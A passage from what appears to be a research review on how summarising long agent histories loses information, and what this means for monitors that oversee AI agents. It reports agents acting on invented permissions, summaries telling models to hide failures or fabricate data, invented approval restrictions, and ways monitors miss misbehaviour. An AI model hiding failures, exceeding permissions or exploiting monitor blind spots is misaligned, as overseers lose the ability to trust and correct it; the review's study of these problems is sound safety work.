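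Another of their results looks doubtful. They compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly. If that 40% held for the whole list, the summary would have contained 800 facts in fewer than four characters each. In the paper's later comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got nothing right at 5× compression or above.

When asked about a lost fact, the models replied that they didn't have the information. But when they lost a requirement, they followed the usual default and gave no sign that anything was missing. A gap in the summary may therefore go unnoticed during ordinary work unless someone asks about the missing information directly.

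### Losing one's place

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of loss. Its agent, which used the model MiniMax-M3, worked in simulated phone and computer applications. It could look up almost any fact it forgot, so losing facts alone shouldn't have done lasting damage. Compaction still lowered the agent's success rate and made it less consistent between runs. As the allowed context shrank, performance fell more on tasks that needed more steps.

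Deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising it, or slightly better, except at the smallest context size, where the agent succeeded in 72.8% of runs with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. This fits the theory of forgetting, since an agent that can observe the state again may need little more than a window of recent events.

Min and colleagues measured the effect of one rewrite by stopping runs at the same point and giving the agent different versions of the past. They used total variation distance to compare its choice of next action with each version to its choice with the full history.

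| What the agent saw | Distance from its behaviour with the full history |
|---|---|
| Previous summary plus recent events word for word | 0.149 |
| New summary that includes the recent events | 0.233 |
| Previous summary with the recent events left out | 0.289 |

The first row contains all the recent events, so its error of 0.149 comes from earlier compactions. This is the accumulated error, measured in behaviour, just before the next rewrite, which raises it to 0.233. Leaving the recent events out altogether gave 0.289, so the summary kept some of their influence but lost more than half of it.

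Much of the damage was to the agent's ability to track its progress. At the end of a task with a 2,000-token limit, the agent stopped in only 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, compared with 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent text. In a separate test, Min and colleagues restarted the agent from 590 points just before and just after compaction. After compaction, its first action was more likely to fail, and it repeated calls more often over the next few steps. Even a summary that lists everything that has happened can fail to make clear what the agent should do next. Min and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effects of missing information from the effects of the agent failing to use information it had.

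### Lost doubts and invented rules

A summary often records only the most likely possibility. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write short, separate claims instead, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". Across three kinds of text adventure, these agents averaged success rates of 72.8% and 79.3%, depending on the model. Agents trained with an earlier summary method that lacked the labels averaged 37.3% and 45.0%.

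The gap can't be due to the labels alone, because the method also trains one model to update the claims and another to act on them. But performance fell when Singh and colleagues removed the full set of labels. They also report that the beliefs' Brier score, an average squared error for probabilities, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a task. They interpret this as better calibration, but the drop doesn't prove it, because the score would also fall for a perfectly calibrated agent as it gathered evidence.

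A list of claims with separate labels is close to a factored belief. It also loses the correlations between facts, unless the agent writes those correlations down as separate claims.

A summary can also state where its contents came from. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that some compaction methods add a note for the agent saying that carried-over statements are claims rather than verified facts. Without such a note, a guess in one summary can look like an established fact in the next.

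Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked more specifically for permissions and restrictions in summaries that the record doesn't support. Each task had a correct ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, which Chu compared with the summary. In one case, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

| Model | Summaries with an invented restriction | Summaries with an invented permission |
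|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates may be higher, because the AI models that reviewed the summaries read only those that a simple program had flagged. Even low rates matter if an agent compacts often. If each of 50 summaries had an independent 2.4% chance of adding a false restriction, about 70% of runs would acquire at least one. Later rewrites would remove some of these restrictions.

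Chu tested whether the false statements changed behaviour by restarting the agent from the same point with those sentences replaced by neutral text. With false permissions removed, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu pooled the first figures only after seeing the results, so they are only suggestive. Removing false restrictions had no significant effect on how often the agent asked for approval in the main planned test, and only a fragile effect in a follow-up.

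Many of the invented restrictions began with a vague line in the agent's instructions about some actions needing approval. When Chu replaced that line with a sentence about where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on one set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on another. The agents still asked for approval about as often as before when it was actually required.

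Chu's models are small, but he cites similar reports from OpenAI about its models during training. In one case, a model followed invented task restrictions from an earlier summary. In two other models, 2.15% and 0.27% of summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI says better grading during training later lowered this rate.

One remedy is to check each update before storing it, while the new evidence is still available. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checker to look for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for claims that the evidence doesn't support. The agent then revises the update. The full system, which also detects when an agent is stuck in a loop, did better than the alternatives on four benchmarks with each of three models, and it performed worse without the check. Like an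 ADF overseer's explicit error, such a check covers only one rewrite, so it may miss errors introduced earlier.

### Does the drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that models in long conversations don't drift ever further from their goals. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between a test model's next-word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour that stays on goal. The divergence moved up and down but didn't grow steadily. In their mathematical model, a fixed share λ of any departure from a long-run level survives each turn, while random disturbances add at most ε. Without outside correction, the divergence eventually stays within about ε/(1 − λ) of that level, which has the same form as Boyen and Koller's bound.

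The evidence for such a level is weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b · D

They read a negative slope b as a force pulling the model back. But the next value of D is a + (1 + b) · D, so if b is −1, the present divergence has no effect on the next one. Without reminders, the slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, so little or no error seems to have carried over between turns, leaving almost nothing to pull back. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which would make the swings grow over time.

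These conversations had only eight turns, which gives seven changes to fit. Even a random walk, which never settles, usually produces a negative slope in a series this short. The models were also older and mostly small, and they could see the full conversation at every turn. The tests therefore provide little evidence about running summaries, where a model must rely on its own earlier account of events.

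Reminders of the goal helped modestly in simulated customer conversations, lowering the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raising another model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the goal by 16% to 27%. In the eight-turn task, the estimated long-run divergence fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B.

If an agent keeps a running summary, any reminder of its goal has to come from a copy that compaction can't alter. When Zahn and Chana stored each of 20 project requirements as a separate database entry, none was lost in any round of compaction.

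## What follows for monitoring AI systems over long periods?

A monitor that watches an agent for days, like the agent itself, can either reread a growing record or rely on a summary of it. Developers have published accounts of both approaches, and the tasks they monitor are getting longer.

### How developers monitor agents now

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*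 (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measures human working time, so it doesn't directly show how much text a monitor has to read.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a system for spotting misuse of a model that can operate a computer. Clicking a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single interaction may not show which. A language model first summarises each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cites representative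 interactions. If the report suggests misuse, a human reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Human raters compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues found the quality of the user-level reports harder to measure, because these reports draw more abstract conclusions.

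In this design, each interaction is rewritten twice, however many interactions there are, whereas a running summary rewrites old events at every update. If 4% of the first-stage summaries are too inaccurate, a report on 300 interactions relies on about 12 faulty summaries, but their errors don't spread to the summaries of other interactions. The design's weakness is closer to that of a factored belief. The model summarises each interaction separately, so it may drop a detail that matters only in combination with details from other interactions.

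OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions so far, and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Many earlier controls judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

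OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the replayed incidents, and it gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't explain how the monitor handles a trajectory too long to read at once.

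### Which parts of the hidden state change?

Researchers proved the bounds on accumulated error for filters with explicit probabilities. Any application of these bounds to language models that read logs is an inference.

An agent's progress through a task changes constantly, so the mixing theorem, under which a system's own random changes remove a share of old errors at each step, could plausibly apply to an overseer's beliefs about that progress. If the overseer wrongly thinks at noon that the agent is still writing tests, it will probably be less wrong by evening, because the agent will have moved on to other work whether or not it was writing tests at noon.

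A disposition, such as a tendency to hide failures, may not change until the developer updates the model. Its mixing rate is then zero between updates, so the theorem doesn't imply that old errors about it will fade. Even if an update came every 10,000 readings and made everything the overseer believed about the old model irrelevant, errors could still build up over the 10,000 readings between updates.

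Combining progress and dispositions in one belief doesn't help. Two starting states that differ in a static fact, such as a disposition, can never lead to the same next state, so the joint mixing rate is also zero. The theory therefore suggests storing beliefs about progress and dispositions separately, and expecting only errors about progress to correct themselves. Doing so discards the correlation between the two, which may matter. If a task is going slowly because the agent is reluctant to do it, the slow progress is evidence about the agent's disposition.

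Even with fixed weights, a model's behaviour can change during a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Good behaviour in the first hour is therefore weaker evidence about the tenth hour than it would be if the model's disposition were fixed.

### Can the evidence tell harmful from benign?

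Evidence can replace change as a way of correcting errors, but only if it distinguishes the explanations that matter. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit that holds for any monitor. Let P₀ be the distribution of records from benign runs and P₁ the distribution from harmful ones. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful runs it blocks and the share of benign runs it approves. If the monitor approves exactly the records in some set A, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ · [P₀(A) − P₁(A)], where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of records from benign and harmful runs. By definition, the difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation (TV) between P₀ and P₁.

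If benign and harmful runs produce identical records, every monitor scores 50%, regardless of its capability or memory. That is why, in the original alarm example, only checking the log could distinguish an off-task agent from a faulty log.

If two kinds of agent produce even slightly different records, longer records make them easier to tell apart. Suppose an alarm sounds in 10% of readings from one kind and 12% from the other. With one reading, no monitor can exceed 51% balanced accuracy. With 1,000 independent readings, counting the alarms gives about 84%. This is the theoretical case for judging whole trajectories instead of single actions.

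Language models may leave much of that evidence unused. Xu constructed records in which a 20-line program could identify every violation. Nine language models, the strongest of them from 2024 and 2025, averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence specifying what to check raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. In these tests, the models mainly failed to identify which comparison to make. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) found a related weakness in monitors that try to predict harm. They did worse when the individual steps looked harmless, and better when the steps shared a clear intention.

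### What if the system responds to its overseer?

Boyen and Koller's theorem bounds the average error over the evidence that a known process would produce. It still holds if the process reacts to what the overseer does, provided the overseer has the correct formula for the reaction. Few developers could write that formula for an AI agent, and without it the average may be based on the wrong probabilities for the evidence. In the changing alarm example, ten alarms in a row occurred in about 0.6% of runs, so the large errors they caused hardly affected the average. If the timing of alarms depended on the overseer's behaviour, such runs could be much more common.

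Selection can make a monitor less effective even if no agent is trying to mislead anyone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate models behave badly and a monitor recognises nine of them. If a developer discards every flagged model, the tenth bad model remains, and the monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to zero. Training a model on a monitor's verdicts could have a similar effect, although the size of that effect is an empirical question.

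The theorem also assumes that the true explanation is among the overseer's hypotheses. This assumption can fail, as it did when OpenAI's evaluations didn't include the failures that led to the pause. A language model has an advantage over a conventional filter here because it can be told to look beyond a fixed list. Sumers and colleagues told theirs to flag openly harmful use of any kind, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which their specification didn't explicitly cover. None of the bounds applies to this ability, so only testing can show how reliable it is.

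### Do monitors get worse as transcripts get longer?

Direct evidence on how transcript length affects monitors is limited and mixed. In a September 2026 test on synthetic transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, Xu found that two of seven older models became much less accurate as transcripts grew, while the other five stayed level or improved slightly. A developer would therefore have to test each monitor at the transcript lengths it will process in use.

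*DeFA* (2026) tested a harder task, finding the exact step where an agent's run went wrong. Its method located the step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Part of that drop is unavoidable because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 5% of the time in a 20-step run and about 1% of the time in an 80-step run. Relative to guessing, the method did no worse on the longer runs, but it would still give an investigator the wrong step most of the time.

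In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) built a monitor that keeps a running summary of a conversation. A language model writes the first summary after three messages and rates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages if it sees no threat and every two if the threat is high. A second model then uses the summary and a record of recent messages and warning signs to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.

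The system flagged all 83 conversations in a collection of real romance scams, which had a median length of 469 messages. But the median detection came at the sixth message, when the system had written only a couple of versions of its summary. The result shows that these scams can be detected early, but it hardly tests the system's memory.

The collection also contains no honest conversations, so a system that flagged everything would have scored just as well. Adnan and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on a second collection, but the honest conversations there had a median of eight messages. In an honest conversation of 469 messages, the system would make about 94 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 61% of such conversations would trigger at least one. Successive checks of the same summary aren't independent, so the real figure could be much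 lower, but it can't be measured on short conversations.

### Rereading the raw log

Keeping the raw log has the strongest support of the practical remedies. In the worked example of expectation propagation, revisiting ten alarms after a log check gave the exact answer. Colaco and Lahjouji's small model recalled far more facts from an archive than from its summaries. Anthropic's reviewers also rely on the originals when they check a report.

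If the overseer rereads the whole log after every step, the total amount it reads grows with the square of the log's length. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, reading the finished log once takes a million tokens, while rereading it after every step takes about 500 million.

| When the overseer rereads the full log | Extra tokens read |
|---|---|
| After every step | 500 million |
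| Every 100 steps | 5.5 million |
| Each time the log has doubled in length | 1 million |

With the doubling schedule, rereading adds less than two full readings of the log, however long the log gets. But the gaps between rereadings also grow, so a mistake late in a long run may go uncorrected for thousands of steps. An overseer could also reread whenever it receives evidence that distinguishes between two explanations, such as the result of a log check. In the alarm example, rereading changed the answer most after evidence of this kind.

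Sumers and colleagues also note that having people read raw logs of traffic that no system has flagged raises privacy concerns, and they apply the same access controls to summaries as to the original text. Rereading a log can't help if it doesn't contain the distinguishing evidence, and it helps less if the reader makes poor use of long records.

### Keeping correlations after a strong interaction

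An overseer that lacks the resources to reread could instead store the correlations it is most likely to need. Boyen and Koller proposed this for parts of a system that have just interacted strongly. It can take little storage. For thirty yes-or-no facts, a factored belief takes 30 numbers, a belief that links the facts in a tree, with no loops, takes 59, and one that records a correlation for every pair takes 465.

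A text summary may need only one sentence to record which facts are linked and which check would settle the question. An overseer that loses this sentence would have to reconstruct that information from the old evidence.

How long an overseer should keep a correlation between two facts depends on how fast the facts change. If each fact has a 0.3 chance of starting afresh before every reading, less than 3% of their covariance is left after five readings, and the overseer can drop it with little loss. If the facts are static, the overseer has to keep it until evidence resolves the question. This measure is supported by filters and worked examples. Extending it to language-model monitors is an inference, and the hard part would be recognising which events have linked two facts.

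### Widening uncertainty on purpose

An overseer can also protect itself from overconfidence by making its belief less certain than the calculation implies. A simple way is to assume that static facts have a small chance u of resetting before each reading. The stored probability p then moves part of the way back to its starting value p₀:

p → (1 − u) · p + u · p₀

González and colleagues' result for one-dimensional Gaussians gives some support for erring on the side of doubt.

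The drawback is that weak evidence no longer accumulates fully. The table shows the effect of three values of u in two earlier examples. In the first, the endless run of ambiguous alarms, the exact probability that the agent is off-task is 0.526. In the second, the agent is dangerous, the overseer starts with a 1% probability that it is, and each reading is 1.1 times as likely if the agent is dangerous as if it is safe.

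| Assumed chance of a reset | Ambiguous alarms: stored probability settles at | Weak evidence of danger: readings to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 49 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.75 | never (settles at 7%) |

A reset chance of 1% does little harm, but it leaves the overseer badly overconfident about the ambiguous alarms. At 10% the overconfidence is smaller, but the overseer never reacts to the dangerous agent, even though evidence against that agent keeps arriving and would make an exact overseer certain. No single value works for both problems. A monitor for slow, subtle misbehaviour would need a very small u and another way to deal with double counting.

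### Testing whether observations are too surprising

An overseer's forecasts can reveal that its beliefs are wrong. If the overseer assigned probability q to a reading, the surprise of that reading is −ln q. When the forecasts are right, the average surprise over many readings should match the average the overseer expected.

In the network outage example, the overseer becomes convinced that something is wrong with the agent or the log, and forecasts an alarm in 90% of readings. It expects an average surprise of 0.33 nats, but the alarm sounds only 60% of the time, so the actual average is 0.98. The overseer also expects two silences in 20 readings and gets about eight. If its forecasts were right, a count that high would occur only about once in 2,400 sets of 20 readings. The test can prompt the overseer to look for a missing hypothesis, but it can't identify the outage.

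The same surprise test cannot detect double counting. After ten ambiguous alarms, the ADF overseer gives a probability of 0.891 to an off-task agent and the same to a faulty log. It forecasts an alarm rate of 89%, and the true rate is 90% if something is wrong. Its forecasts are nearly perfect even as its belief about the agent gets more wrong. The test checks only how well a monitor predicts the readings, so a monitor can pass it for years and still be certain that an innocent agent is at fault.

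The calculation takes almost no extra work if the overseer already makes numerical forecasts. A language model that only writes summaries would have to be set up to make these forecasts, and someone would have to check their calibration. Repeated testing also causes false alarms unless the overseer uses a method designed for it, such as the sequential tests described earlier.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a related measure that needs no labels and no examples of healthy behaviour. It asks how much a message reduces the uncertainty about the next one, once the message before it is known. Write S for the message that a participant receives, A for its reply and S′ for the message that comes back. The measure is

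I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

The measure divides the information that A gives about S′ when S is already known by the uncertainty about S′ given S alone. Replacing each reply with one from another turn cut the measure by 87% to 92%, so it responds to a broken connection between messages. But of 58 conversations between a person and a language model, only 25 gave a usable reading for the model's side and 36 for the person's side. Hafez and colleagues haven't tested an alert threshold, a false-alarm rate or the delay before a warning. They also point out that the measure could stay normal while the agent does the wrong task.

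### Auditing a sample with a more capable overseer

A more capable overseer could read a random sample of raw logs and form its own belief about each. Comparing these beliefs with the monitor's would estimate the accumulated error, which the monitor can't otherwise measure. The more capable overseer would have to work from the raw logs because the monitor's summaries may already have lost important information.

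The number of audits depends on how rare the problem is. If a share p of records contains a fault and the auditor always recognises it, k random audits find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The auditor has to read about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in one record in 1,000. If it recognises only half the faults in the records it reads, it has to read about 6,000.

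*AutoRAS* (2026) compared four monitors with human judgments on 100 short records of agents answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The monitors had to mark which of nine types of failure were present in each record.

| Monitor | Agreement with people | Cost for 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 96.6% | $3.62 |
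| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | $4.89 |

GPT-5.4 disagreed with people on 32 of the 900 judgments, compared with 46 for GPT-4o-mini, but cost about 16 times as much. At GPT-5.4's price, 3,000 audits would cost about $150. Auditing long runs would cost far more. If auditing an 800,000-token log cost $13, the amount Tirmazi and colleagues calculated for condensing one, 3,000 audits would cost $39,000.

The agreement figures may also overstate how well all four monitors perform. Most records probably show few of the nine failures, and if each showed exactly one, a monitor that never reported a failure would still agree with people 89% of the time. These results don't show that a stronger auditor catches many more serious faults. In Xu's tests too, naming the right comparison made a large difference, while the models' capability had no detectable relation to their scores. Auditors may therefore get more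 from their budget by spending part of it on better instructions.

Reviewing random records wastes effort when faults are rare, but reviewing only flagged ones misses whatever the monitor overlooks. Anthropic's practice of reading both cited and random interactions is a sensible compromise, although its reviewers do this only after a report seems suspicious. Finding what the monitor misses would also require auditing some users whose reports seemed normal.

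### Reading the weights instead

Even a large audit will probably miss failures that occur once in a million runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, is trying to estimate the probability of such failures from a network's weights. Its method resembles assumed density filtering, with the network's layers in place of time steps.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. The goal is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The usual approach is to run many random inputs through the network and average the outputs.

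Cumulant propagation carries a simplified description of all possible activations through the network instead. Cumulants are statistics of a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The method tracks them up to a chosen order K. For K = 2 it works as follows:

1. Start with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the inputs.
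2. At each weight matrix W, replace μ by Wμ and Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, treat the incoming activations as Gaussian. Calculate the new means and variances under that assumption, and approximate the new covariances.
4. Keep only these means, variances and covariances, and go on to the next layer.

Step 3 is essentially a projection onto Gaussians. No evidence arrives between layers, so nothing corrects the errors. Each layer is also a deterministic function, so the mixing theorem doesn't guarantee that errors will fade.

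Wu and colleagues proved that, for random weights and a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high. The saving is proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments covered more common ones. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4.

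The choice of statistics was critical. When Wu and colleagues calculated each unit's variance with the same shortcut they used for covariances, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider. The projection still stored the same number of statistics, but it no longer preserved the right ones.

Errors also grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to

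(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. Their tests roughly match this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4, whereas the error from sampling doesn't increase with depth. They believe a method without this growth is possible but haven't found one. Accumulated error is thus an open problem here even when the weights are random and the overseer can read every one of them.

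The method is most useful for rare events. In one test, the final layer computed whether a value exceeded a threshold, and the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its typical relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, sampling would almost always produce no such events, and for events this rare it does worse than guessing zero.

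All these guarantees assume random weights. Training selects weights for the behavior they produce, which can create the coordinated structure that the approximation ignores. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

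*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) tests related methods on trained networks. It treats the weights as uncertain and the input as known, so the comparison with ARC's work is indirect. Methods that carried only means and variances or covariances from layer to layer worked well on inputs like the training data. They failed worst where training data had been scarce, and such unfamiliar inputs are among the most important for a safety monitor.

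ARC hopes to watch the network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use that record to improve the estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, gives a reason not to wait until training ends. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide structure this way, the training history would contain evidence that nobody could recover from them afterward.

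The plan is still at an early stage. According to the same overview, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate. The overview adds that solving simple examples would be a major advance, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".
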